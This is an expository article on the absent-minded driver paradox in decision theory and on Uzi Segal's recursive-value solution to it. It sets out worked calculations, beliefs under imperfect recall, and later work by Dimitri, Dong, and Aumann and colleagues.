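# Uzi Segal's solution to the absent-minded driver paradox

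## The absent-minded driver and the conflict between plan and action

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory. A driver chooses the best available plan for getting home, but on the road he seems to have reason to depart from it, although nothing unexpected has happened and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show how the usual models of choice become ambiguous when people forget, and it soon drew more attention than the rest of their paper. The economist Uzi Segal gave one of the shortest answers in his three-page article *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again* (2000), which concerns a single step in the driver's calculation, the value he puts on reaching the next intersection.

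### The drive home

The driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. His highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, with a payoff of 1. He judges a course of action by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

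The two intersections look the same to the driver, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out external aids to memory, so he cannot leave himself a note.

Game theorists describe such a situation with information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart, although he knows he is at one of them and can form beliefs about which. The driver's two intersections form one information set. A strategy gives one instruction for each information set, so the same instruction applies at both intersections, and the driver cannot carry out the plan "continue at the first, exit at the second."

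A person has perfect recall if, at every decision point, he remembers which information sets he has passed through and what he did at each. Otherwise, he has imperfect recall. Usually this means he has forgotten a particular fact. For example, he may remember hiding a key but not which drawer he put it in. Absent-mindedness is a stranger kind of imperfect recall, in which the decision maker cannot tell whether he has already faced the same choice on the same path. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still define the terms this way in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*.

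### Without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. In the bar he compares two plans. If he exits whenever he sees an intersection, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. His best plan is therefore to continue, which means giving up on reaching home.

Now he arrives at an intersection. Someone who always continues passes through both intersections, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting would bring 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2. Continuing would bring only 1, so he would rather exit.

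The driver's reasoning is hard to sustain, because if he is the sort who exits, he would have left the highway at the first intersection. He must therefore still be at the first, where exiting is the worst thing he can do. Piccione and Rubinstein call this reasoning circular. They also distinguish the case from familiar time inconsistency, in which a person abandons a plan because his tastes have changed or he has learned something. The driver already knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences over home, motel and disaster have not changed. The case brings two principles into conflict. One is that a person who has chosen well need not choose again until his information or preferences change. The other is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

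In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the first round of commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist that the example already has its full force in this version, since a rational person may have no random device available. In most of the later discussion, however, the driver does have one.

### With a coin

The driver's expected payoff depends on when he tosses his coin. If he tosses it once in the bar, to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", his payoff is either 0 or 1. He can do better by tossing it at each intersection, because he might then continue at the first and exit at the second. With a fair coin, he has a one-in-four chance of getting home and a one-in-four chance of ending up at the motel, so his expected payoff is 1.25.

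Let p be the probability with which he continues at an intersection, necessarily the same at both. He exits at the first with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan value, the expected payoff of p as he calculates it in the bar, is

(1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, and its value is 4/3.

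Absent-mindedness makes the coin useful. In other decision problems, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of an action at any one information set, so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1 and the person does not randomise. The driver can meet the same information set twice on one trip, which puts the square of p into the formula and allows a maximum between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a 1957 result of Isbell's, prove that randomising at the decision points can beat every fixed plan only when the decision maker is absent-minded.

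### What he believes at an intersection

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, call the moment before the drive the planning stage and the moment at an intersection the action stage. At the action stage, the driver needs a belief α, the probability he assigns to being at the first intersection.

Imagine 900 trips with p = 2/3. The driver comes to the first intersection 900 times and to the second 600 times, which makes 1,500 arrivals. Of these, 900 are at the first intersection, a share of 3/5. For any p, the second intersection receives p arrivals for each arrival at the first, so

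α = 1/(1 + p).

Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs of this kind consistent with the plan. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities on new evidence, but only in form. The chances of reaching the first and second intersections add up to 1 + p, which is more than 1, because a driver who reaches the second has also been at the first.

One alternative is to split the probability of each trip equally among the intersections it passes through, which gives α = 2/3 at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this reasonable too, and have no firm view on which rule is right. They use the frequency rule, but the conflict between plan and action remains in their calculation under either rule.

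### The change of plan

At the intersection the driver reviews his plan. If he is at the first intersection, a given p is worth what it was worth in the bar, p² + 4p(1 − p). If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), since only the motel and home remain. The standard action-stage value weights the two cases by his belief:

α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

The driver reached the intersection by following a plan with p = 2/3, so he sets α to 3/5 and keeps it fixed while he considers other values of p.

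| p | Plan value (also the value at the first intersection) | Value at the second intersection | Action-stage value with α = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping to the plan gives him an expected payoff of 1.6. His best choice is p = 1/3, which gives 1.8, so he wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. Lowering p from 2/3 to 1/3 reduces his expected payoff by 1/3 if he is at the first intersection and raises it by 1 if he is at the second, and he now gives the second a probability of 2/5. When he planned in the bar, he counted only the loss. But a driver who regularly followed this reasoning and used p = 1/3 at every intersection would average 1 per trip, no better than he could do without a coin.

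For other beliefs the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. It equals 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning the driver is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein think this belief is unreasonable for someone who continues two times out of three.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, considers it a mistake to hold α fixed, because a driver who expects to use the new p at every intersection should change his belief along with it. If α changes with p, the best p is about 0.53, with a value of about 1.67. This p differs from the one found with α fixed, but it is still not 2/3.

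### The change in value

The row for p = 2/3 shows a separate oddity. Even if the driver never thinks of changing his plan, he values it at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road. Grove and Halpern, whose comment Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, illustrate this with an offer. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. He would reject the same offer as soon as he reached an intersection, although he always knew he would reach one. Rabinowicz likewise observes in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) that the driver revalues his strategy because circumstances have changed, although he expected the change.

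The extra value at the action stage comes from averaging over arrivals instead of trips. Of the 900 trips, the driver exits at once on 300 and gets 0, gets home on 200, and reaches the motel on 400. The payoffs add up to 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. Each trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two arrivals, so averaging over arrivals counts its payoff twice. The total is then 2,400 over 1,500 arrivals, or 1.6 per arrival.

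This shift occurs even when no one has a decision to make about the route. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, which exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. Someone offers the passenger a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket is worth $25 and he declines. At an intersection, he believes with probability 2/3 that he is at the first, which makes his chance of winning 1/3 and the ticket worth about $33, so he buys. A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, because he buys a second ticket only on trips where the car has already passed the first exit. He would break even at a price of $33⅓, which is also the price that seems fair to him at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues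 take this agreement as support for the belief of 2/3.

So a plan can rise in value on the road without any error on the driver's part, and the rise alone gives him no reason to abandon it. If every p gained the same amount, he would still prefer 2/3. The conflict with the plan arises because low values of p gain more than high ones. Schwarz also separates the question of why the driver comes to favour a different action from the question of why he expects a different payoff from the same action.

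### The plan he would not revise

A plan is time-consistent if the decision maker has no reason to change it while carrying it out. For the driver, this means that p must still be the best choice given the belief α that results from it. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best p gives (4 − 3p)/6, which equals p only at p = 4/9.

The only time-consistent plan is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. (One passage of Piccione and Rubinstein's reply gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but the calculation gives 4/9, and an earlier passage there gives 5/9 as the probability of exiting.) The driver's belief under this plan is α = 9/13, and the plan value is 32/27, about 1.19. That is less than the 4/3 from the best plan, which is not time-consistent, and also less than the 1.25 from a fair coin.

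If the driver switches to 1/3, he has reason to revise his plan again. His belief that he is at the first intersection rises to 3/4 and the best p becomes 1/2; from 1/2 it moves to 5/12, and so on, in ever smaller swings around 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their test of time consistency is demanding. The driver compares plans as though he could commit himself to the new one for the rest of the trip, which is naive if he knows that he may revise it at the next intersection. They do not conclude that he should exit with probability 5/9, and they regard commitment to the original plan as "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they have difficulty saying what is wrong with the reasoning that leads him away from it.

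Each assumption in that reasoning can be disputed. The driver believes that he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5. He also takes himself to control more than his present action, since when he considers p = 1/3, he assumes that he will use 1/3 at the next intersection too, if there is one. Several replies in the 1997 symposium on the paradox, including that of Aumann and colleagues, instead assume one-action control, under which he chooses only what to do now and takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given.

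The remaining ingredient is the value of the next intersection. It appears in the first bracket of the formula, p times [p + 4(1 − p)], which is the chance of getting to the next intersection multiplied by the value of being there. At p = 2/3 the value is 2, which is correct for someone who knows that he has reached the second intersection. But when the driver gets there, he will be as unsure of where he is as he is now, and he will value his position accordingly. Segal proposes to replace this value with the utility the driver will actually have on arrival.

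## Segal's proposal to count the utility the driver will actually have

Segal had a manuscript of his solution in circulation in 1995, the year Piccione and Rubinstein submitted their paper on the paradox, in September. In their 1997 reply, Piccione and Rubinstein mention the manuscript, along with work by Dekel and Gul and by Matsui, as a view that the symposium did not include. The manuscript already had its final title, *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again*, but *Economics Letters* did not publish it until April 2000.

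The one-sentence abstract offers "a possible solution" in which the decision maker, when he optimises, counts "the utility he will actually have" later rather than the level he should have.

At p = 2/3, the standard calculation values the next intersection at 2, which is the utility the driver should have there, since it is correct for someone who knows where he is. But when he arrives, he will again think he is probably at the first intersection, so the utility he will actually have is the same as the one he has at an intersection now.

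The title makes sense on this reading. A driver who uses the figure of 2 admits that he is confused now but fools himself into believing that he won't be confused at the next intersection.

### The recursive value

The equations for the driver follow Dong's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Incorporating Different Frameworks to Interpret Imperfect Recall*, which takes the method from the economist Nicola Dimitri. In *Dynamic consistency in extensive form decision problems* (2009), Dimitri credits Segal's article and his own 1999 paper with developing the approach independently.

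Let V be the value of being at an intersection for a driver who continues with probability p. He believes with probability α that he is at the first intersection. If he is, he either exits and gets 0, or continues, with probability p, and finds himself at an intersection again. He values that at V. If he is at the second intersection, his expected payoff is p + 4(1 − p), as before. Therefore

V = α·pV + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

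The only change from the standard action-stage value is that V replaces p + 4(1 − p) as the value of the next intersection. Dimitri calls the assumption behind this step welfare symmetry, meaning that the driver values both intersections equally because he cannot tell them apart.

The equation has a definite solution even though V appears on both sides. Suppose the driver has p = 2/3 and α = 3/5, and begins by valuing the next intersection at 2. His present position is then worth 0.6 × (2/3) × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, which is where the standard calculation stops. But if an intersection is worth 1.6 to him, he should expect to value the next one at 1.6, not 2. Replacing the 2 he assigned to the next intersection with 1.6 gives 1.44, repeating the step with 1.44 gives 1.376, and the results continue to fall towards 4/3. The solution is 4/3 because it is the only value that the calculation leaves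 unchanged.

The same answer comes directly from the algebra. Moving the terms in V to one side gives

V(1 − αp) = (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With the long-run frequency belief α = 1/(1 + p), the bracket on the left is 1/(1 + p) and 1 − α is p/(1 + p). The common factor 1/(1 + p) cancels, which leaves

V = p(4 − 3p) = 4p − 3p².

This is the plan value, the expected payoff that the driver calculated in the bar. At p = 2/3 both sides of the original equation agree:

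0.6 × (2/3) × (4/3) + 0.4 × 2 = 4/3.

### Why the value stays the same

It may seem surprising that a belief about location, which the driver does not need in the bar, drops out of the answer. Counting trips shows why. On 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver makes 1,500 arrivals and attaches the value V to each. Of his 900 arrivals at the first intersection, 300 end in an exit that pays 0, and 600 lead to another arrival, which he values at V. His 600 arrivals at the second intersection bring 200 payoffs of 4 and 400 payoffs of 1, or 1,200 in all. So

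1,500V = 600V + 1,200.

Subtracting 600V from both sides leaves 900V = 1,200, so V, the average over the 900 trips, is 4/3. The standard calculation has 1,200 in place of 600V, so it counts the same payoffs twice. The recursive equation counts each payoff once, at the intersection where the driver leaves the highway or passes the last exit.

With the recursive value, the value of an unchanged plan no longer rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 on the road. In both places, the driver will consider 4/3 a fair offer for giving up the trip.

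The driver also no longer changes his plan. V equals the plan value at every p, so he ranks all values of p as he did in the bar. The table compares V with the standard action-stage value when the driver adjusts his belief to each p.

| p | Belief α | Standard action-stage value | Recursive value V, equal to the plan value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
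| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

With these beliefs, the standard value is always 2/(1 + p) times the plan value. The 2 comes from the double counting, and 1 + p is the average number of arrivals per trip. The multiplier falls from 1.5 at p = 1/3 to 1.2 at p = 2/3, which favours exiting. This is why Schwarz's correction, in which the belief changes with p, moved the driver's choice only to about 0.53. Replacing the standard value with V removes the multiplier, and the best p is then 2/3.

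The top and bottom rows cover the driver who has no coin. If he always exits, he must be at the first intersection, and V is 0. If he always continues, he gives each intersection a probability of 1/2, so V = V/2 + 1/2, which gives V = 1. He therefore prefers to continue, as he did in the bar. In the original puzzle he valued exiting at 2 because he kept the belief of someone who always continues while considering a plan to always exit.

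The plan with p = 4/9 is the only time-consistent one under the standard calculation, but its recursive value is just 32/27, the same as its plan value, so a driver who compares plans by V has no reason to prefer it to p = 2/3.

### Other payoffs and longer highways

This agreement could be a coincidence of the numbers 0, 4 and 1. To rule that out, let the payoffs be a at the first exit, b at the second exit and c at the end of the highway. The derivation below and the one after it, for longer highways, are not from the published papers. They apply Dong's equation for the driver to new cases.

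The plan value is now

(1 − p)a + p(1 − p)b + p²c.

At an intersection, the recursive value satisfies

V = α[(1 − p)a + pV] + (1 − α)[(1 − p)b + pc].

The term in a was missing before only because a was 0. Setting α = 1/(1 + p) and multiplying through by 1 + p gives

(1 + p)V = (1 − p)a + pV + p(1 − p)b + p²c.

Subtracting pV from both sides leaves V on the left and the plan value on the right. This step doesn't depend on the values of the three payoffs, so the result holds whatever they are.

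For example, suppose the first exit leads to a decent inn with a payoff of 2, the second leads home with a payoff of 6, and the end of the highway is worth 0. The plan value is 2 + 4p − 6p². It is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 8/3. At an intersection the driver's belief is α = 3/4, and the recursive equation again gives 8/3:

0.75 × [(2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × (8/3)] + 0.25 × (2/3) × 6 = 8/3.

Under the standard calculation with α fixed at 3/4, the driver would value his plan at 3 and want to lower p to 1/6. The original conflict therefore also arises with these payoffs, and the recursive value removes it in the same way.

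Now let the highway have n intersections, all in one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the story becomes more realistic if the driver has to find the 17th. He reaches the k-th intersection with probability pᵏ⁻¹, so his average number of arrivals per trip is

S = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹.

Under Piccione and Rubinstein's frequency rule, the driver believes he is at the k-th intersection with probability pᵏ⁻¹/S. With two intersections, the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p).

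Let xₖ be the payoff at the k-th exit and m the payoff for driving past them all. The plan value, W, is the sum of pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)xₖ over all the exits, plus pⁿm. At every intersection except the last, continuing leads to another one, which the driver values at V. At the last, continuing pays m. Weighting each case by his belief and multiplying through by S gives

S·V = W + (p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹)V.

The sum in brackets is S − 1, so V = W. On each trip, every arrival after the first has a matching continuation. The driver values both at V, so they cancel and leave one arrival per trip.

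Suppose there are three intersections. The first two exits pay 0, the third leads home and pays 4, and the motel again pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth 4p² − 3p³. The best plan is p = 8/9, which is worth 256/243, or about 1.05. Under this plan, the driver makes 2.68 arrivals per trip on average. The standard calculation counts every positive payoff three times, once at each intersection on the way to it, and gives the same plan a value of about 1.18. The recursive value is 1.05, the same as the value calculated in the bar.

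The agreement therefore holds for every p, every set of payoffs and any number of intersections on a single road. Dimitri and Dong both prove results for much wider classes of decision problem.

### What Segal's driver controls

The economics database IDEAS lists only two papers that cite Segal's article, one by Dimitri and the other by Lambert, Marple and Shoham. They describe Segal's idea differently.

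In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) introduce a theory in which a player forms expectations about her later decisions but controls only her immediate action. They present this as equivalent to Segal's point that the player can reoptimise her plan at any time but cannot commit to the new one.

This fits the abstract. A driver who wants to lower p from 2/3 to 1/3 counts on still using 1/3 at the next intersection, but he cannot commit himself to that now. The utility he should have is what he would get by keeping to the new plan, while the utility he will actually have depends on what he does when he arrives. The title also fits, since the driver fools himself by believing that this revision will be his last.

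Dong places Segal in the opposite group, the "one-self" approaches, which assume that the driver controls all his future actions. In Dong's account, Segal treats the problem as a lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. On this account, the lottery at an intersection should differ from the one in the bar, and the paradox arises because Piccione and Rubinstein define the two identically. Dong also says Segal's model differs from Dimitri's, which is hard to reconcile with Dimitri's statement that he and Segal developed the same approach.

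The disagreement about control affects the answer. Suppose the driver's plan is p = 2/3 and he can choose only what to do now. If he values the next intersection at V = 4/3, continuing is worth 0.6 × (4/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he exits and abandons the plan. For him to keep to the plan, he must value the next intersection at 2, the payoff he can expect there if he continues with probability 2/3. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to deviate.

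The recursive value therefore supports the best plan, p = 2/3, when the driver compares values of p for both intersections at once and adjusts his belief to each value, but not when he controls only his present action. In that case, the plan remains optimal because he counts the payoff that his later behaviour will bring, however confused he is when he gets there.

"The utility he will actually have" could refer to either quantity, and the abstract does not specify which. The main evidence for V is Dimitri's credit to Segal. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, adds some support by listing "recursive utility" among the keywords for Segal's article. That term usually describes models in which the value of a position depends on the value of the next. The remark by Lambert and colleagues instead suggests a driver who cannot bind himself and has to predict his own behaviour.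 The equation for V is therefore one precise version of Segal's proposal that certainly matches the plan value, but it is less certain to match the model in his article.

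## What the result assumes and how far it extends

The recursive value V matches the plan value only if the driver adjusts his belief to each p he considers using at both intersections. Two tests show what happens without that adjustment. The calculations below are not from the published papers unless a source is named.

### If the belief stays fixed

Suppose the driver has planned p = 2/3 and believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. He keeps this belief while he considers other values of p, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, but he values the next intersection at V. For a fixed α, the recursive equation gives

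V = (1 − α)(4 − 3p)/(1 − αp).

With α = 3/5, V is 4/3 at p = 2/3, 1.5 at p = 1/3 and 1.6 at p = 0. The driver therefore exits, which again conflicts with his plan.

For other beliefs, always exiting is worth 4(1 − α) and always continuing is worth 1, and V moves steadily from one to the other as p rises. He prefers to exit if α is below 3/4 and to continue if it is above. At 3/4, V is 1 for every p, so he has no reason to change his plan. The plan p = 1/3 produces this belief, so it is self-confirming, meaning that it is a best choice given the belief it produces. But it earns only 1 per trip, which is the most he could get without a coin.

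Always exiting is also self-confirming, in a degenerate way. A driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first intersection, and V is 0 for every p below 1, so no alternative looks better.

Under the standard calculation with a fixed belief, the self-confirming plan was p = 4/9, worth about 1.19. So if the belief stays fixed, putting V into the calculation leaves the driver worse off than before.

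### If he controls only his present action

Now suppose he can change only what he does at this intersection. With a plan of 2/3 and the next intersection valued at 4/3, exiting is worth 1.6 and continuing 1.2, as before. For a plan p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing (5p − 3p²)/(1 + p). The two are equal at p = 1/3, where both are worth 1, and at p = 0, where both are worth 0. If p is above 1/3, he exits.

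Both tests lead to 1/3 because, with α fixed, a higher p raises V only if continuing is better than exiting at the present intersection.

The table compares these results with those from the ordinary value of the second intersection, 4 − 3p. It leaves out the degenerate case p = 0.

| What the driver can vary | Chosen p if the next intersection is worth 4 − 3p | Chosen p if it is worth V |
|---|---|---|
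| p at both intersections, with the belief adjusted | about 0.53 | 2/3 |
| p at both intersections, with the belief fixed | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Only the present action | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The best plan survives in two of the six cases.

### Whether the belief may move

It is not obvious that a driver who is already at an intersection may let his belief change with the p he is considering. If he is at the second one, he got there by tossing a coin that gave him a 2/3 probability of continuing, and his decision now can't change the odds of that toss. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines equilibrium in line with this reasoning. The player assumes that she has followed her strategy so far and will keep following it, and asks only whether her present action is the best one. For the driver, that would leave α at 3/5.

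The counterargument is that he would have reasoned the same way at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to treat a change of action now as no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They are writing about the future, but the point applies equally to the past. If he reaches 1/3 by good reasoning here, he also reached 1/3 at any earlier intersection, and the belief that goes with 1/3 is 3/4.

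Dong builds this into the recursive method. The driver reconsiders at every intersection. He cannot remember switching plans at an earlier one, since that would tell him he had already passed it. So he starts each time from the original plan and expects to reach the same conclusion. Dong agrees with Aumann and colleagues that expecting the same action elsewhere is different from deciding it, and gives the driver control of his present action only. But the driver's expectation about the other intersection still changes whenever he considers a new p. Dong concedes that if several strategies are tied for best, nothing guarantees that the driver picks the same one each time.

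Whether α should change therefore depends on how often the driver reconsiders. If a passenger unexpectedly asks him to think again, once in his life, he has used 2/3 until now and his belief should reflect that. If he thinks again at every intersection, his belief should reflect the result of that rethinking. The recursive method fits the second case, but there the driver is in effect choosing a rule for the whole trip, as he did in the bar, so it is less surprising that he chooses the same one.

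### One intersection with two values

A more serious objection is that the recursive equation assigns two different values to the second intersection. At p = 2/3, it is worth 2 if the driver is there now, but 4/3 if he is at the first intersection and will get there next. Yet from the second intersection he gets home with probability 1/3 and otherwise reaches the motel, whether or not he remembers the first. Forgetting changes his belief about where he is but not the payoffs, so it is hard to see why it should change the intersection's value.

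Acting on the lower figure could cost him money. Suppose the payoffs are cash, and at every intersection someone offers him 1.5 in exchange for his payoff from the rest of the drive. The deal takes effect only if he is at the first intersection and continues. He values the next intersection at 4/3, so he accepts. On 900 trips, he reaches the second intersection 600 times, so he collects 900 from the buyer and gives up payoffs of 1,200.

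The gap is widest for a driver who always exits. He values the next intersection at 0 because he expects to believe on arrival that he is at the first one. But if he did get there, he would exit and get home, for a payoff of 4.

The best reply, based on the contrast in Segal's abstract, is that a value of 2 assumes knowledge the driver won't have at the next intersection, so he should evaluate each point as he will when he arrives there.

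This has a precedent in ordinary decision problems. Dong shows that with perfect recall, the value of an information set can be calculated either directly from the final payoffs or step by step from the values of the information sets that come next, and both methods give the same answer. With imperfect recall the answers can differ, and the reply amounts to keeping the step-by-step method.

This explains where the 4/3 comes from, but it doesn't give the driver a good reason to act on it. Someone who hides cash in a winter coat may know that he will forget about it and then think the coat is worth little. The cash still adds to the coat's value today. His later opinion matters only if it will affect what he does, for example if he is likely to give the coat away. V is calculated for a given p, so the driver's behaviour at the next intersection is already settled, and his opinion when he gets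 there makes no difference to his payoff.

V is easier to defend as a way of keeping accounts. The forgetful passenger's ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. With a belief of 2/3, the recursive equation is V = (2/3)(1/2)V + (1/3)(1/2)(100), so the ticket is worth $25, which is the break-even price for a passenger who buys one ticket per trip. A passenger who buys one at every intersection breaks even at $33⅓. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that under absent-mindedness a game's value partway through play is not well defined without further assumptions. The two ticket prices illustrate this, since each is correct for a different pattern of sales.

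The driver also does not need equal values to keep his plan. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's valuation changes on the road, but considers the danger that he will go back on his strategy "only apparent".

### Dimitri's theorem

Dimitri first applied the method to the driver in a 1999 working paper. Dimitri's more general article, a 2005 working paper published in 2009, starts from two main assumptions and a proposition about the driver. The assumptions are welfare symmetry, which means that value is equal throughout an information set, and belief consistency, which means that the decision maker's beliefs match the strategy. Both tests above keep welfare symmetry but let the driver consider alternatives without adjusting his belief to them.

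From there, Dimitri proves that choices are dynamically consistent in a large class of finite decision problems "without nature", those in which chance makes no moves, though the decision maker may still randomise. In Dong's account, if an action takes the decision maker out of his present information set, Dimitri values the position he reaches at the expected payoff of the problem that starts there.

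### Forgotten information

The restriction to problems without chance moves excludes a common kind of forgetting, in which a person learns how something turned out and later forgets it. Dong uses the following example to extend the method to such cases.

After agreeing to take part, a person sees the result of a fair coin toss. He can stop and receive 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets the result and has to choose left or right. After heads, left pays 5 and right pays 0. After tails, left pays 0 and right pays 6. The best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and choose right. It pays 2 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 4.

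Suppose the coin lands heads. The person notices that going on and choosing left would give him 5, while his plan gives him only 2. He wants to change his plan even though he isn't absent-minded.

Dong's solution uses a "sophisticated" decision maker, who thinks of each action as leading to an information set rather than to a particular point within it. After heads, he knows that if he goes on, he will later be unable to rule out tails. He therefore already counts the payoffs that left and right would bring after tails, although he knows he cannot get them.

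A correction factor, λ, adjusts the value of the next information set. It is the total probability of reaching that set divided by the probability of reaching it by a move from the current set. If the person goes on after both heads and tails, he always reaches the final choice, but he reaches it through heads only half the time, so λ is 2. For moves within the same information set, such as the driver's move to the next intersection, λ is 1. When several chains of information sets lead to the same final outcome, Dong averages over them so that the outcome's payoff is not counted more than once.

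Let a be the probability of going on after heads and x the probability of choosing left, and suppose the person always goes on after tails. After heads, Dong's formula gives

2(1 − a) + 5ax + 6(1 − x).

The original plan, a = 0 and x = 0, has a value of 8. Going on and choosing left has a value of 5, so the person keeps to his plan.

The figure of 8 is twice the plan value of 4, because heads comes up half the time and the formula divides by that probability. It cannot be an expected payoff, since the most he could ever receive is 6. As long as he always goes on after tails, the formula doubles every plan's value, so the plans rank as they did before the toss. The rule therefore works by restoring the earlier ranking, even though he now knows that half of the cases in it are impossible.

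He probably does not need this protection. In Piccione and Rubinstein's battlefield story for a case of this kind, an officer cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can send an order to fire. If the person can likewise carry the instruction "left" to his final choice, changing the plan really does gain him 3, and following the rule means giving that up. But as Dong points out, someone who notices that his instruction has changed can work out how the coin landed, so he has not really forgotten. If he forgets the instruction too, he will choose right as originally planned and get 0, so he should stop and take the 2. He can work that out without a correction factor.

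### When the best plan is the consistent one

Dong's main theorem is that a plan is optimal in advance exactly when it passes a general test based on the recursive rule. A plan passes if, at every information set it can reach, the decision maker would not gain by changing his behaviour there and at the information sets that can follow. He measures the gain by the recursive rule, with beliefs that match the changed plan. With perfect recall, the test is the same as ordinary time consistency.

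Being able to change later behaviour matters when people forget their own actions. In another of Dong's examples, a person makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. Two lefts pay 1, two rights pay 2, and any mixture pays 0. If he could change only one choice at a time, he could not improve on a plan of two lefts. Under Dong's test he can change both when he makes the first choice, so only two rights passes.

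The theorem depends on how one reads the correction factor, λ. Dong's general definition sets λ to 0 when a plan gives no chance of moving from the present information set to the next. In the coin example, the best plan is to stop after heads, so this definition gives it a value of 2. That is less than the 5 for changing to left, so the best plan fails the test. It passes under the formula used in the example, which corresponds to letting the probability of going on after heads approach 0 without reaching it.

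The theorem also excludes problems in which either of two information sets can come before the other. Suppose a driver is equally likely to meet either of two distinguishable junctions first, and he can't tell at either whether he has passed the other. He gets 4 if he leaves at the first junction he meets, 0 if he leaves at the second, and 3 if he drives past both. (These payoffs are not Dong's.) If he plans to continue at both junctions, he gets 3. Changing the plan at just one junction lowers his average to 2, so he sees no reason to change it, although planning to leave at both would get him 4.

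To cover such problems, Dong lets the decision maker reconsider at several information sets at once, and proves that the plans that pass this stricter test are exactly those that are optimal in advance. One direction is immediate, because the recursive value equals the plan value when he reconsiders at all the information sets together.

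## Other ways of resolving the conflict

The recursive value V changes only the value of the next intersection in the driver's calculation. Most rival answers keep that value at 4 − 3p, his expected payoff from there, and change either what he controls at an intersection or what he believes about where he is. Under a few, the conflict remains and he should depart from the best plan.

### Controlling only the present action

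Aumann and colleagues deny that there is a paradox, although they agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road. They assume that at an intersection he can decide only what to do there, and that he knows he would reason the same way at the other intersection.

Let q be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other intersection. His belief is then α = 1/(1 + q), which weights the two intersections in the ratio 1 to q. At the first intersection, continuing brings 4 − 3q and exiting brings 0. At the second, continuing brings 1 and exiting brings 4, so continuing costs him 3. The gain and the loss balance when

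4 − 3q = 3q,

which gives q = 2/3. If q is lower, he continues for certain, and if it is higher, he exits for certain. In either case he would be doing something here that he does not expect of himself at the other intersection, which breaks the second condition. Only 2/3 remains. Continuing and exiting are then both worth 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

This is also the best plan, and that is not a coincidence. A small increase in p changes what the driver does at both intersections. Weighted by how often he gets to each one, the effects are 4 − 3p at the first and −3p at the second, which add up to the slope of the plan value, 4 − 6p. The frequency rule for beliefs uses the same weights, and Piccione and Rubinstein use this to prove that a plan that is optimal in advance always passes the test of one-action control. The proof needs the frequency rule. If the driver instead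 splits the probability of each trip equally among its intersections, α is 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he abandons the plan and continues for certain.

Schwarz is dissatisfied with this solution because it leaves the driver indifferent. If every action is worth 1.6, the calculation gives the driver no reason to use a coin that continues two times in three, so it is hard to see how he can be certain that he uses one at the other intersection. The solution also doesn't rank the other coins, which matters if he doesn't have a coin with those odds.

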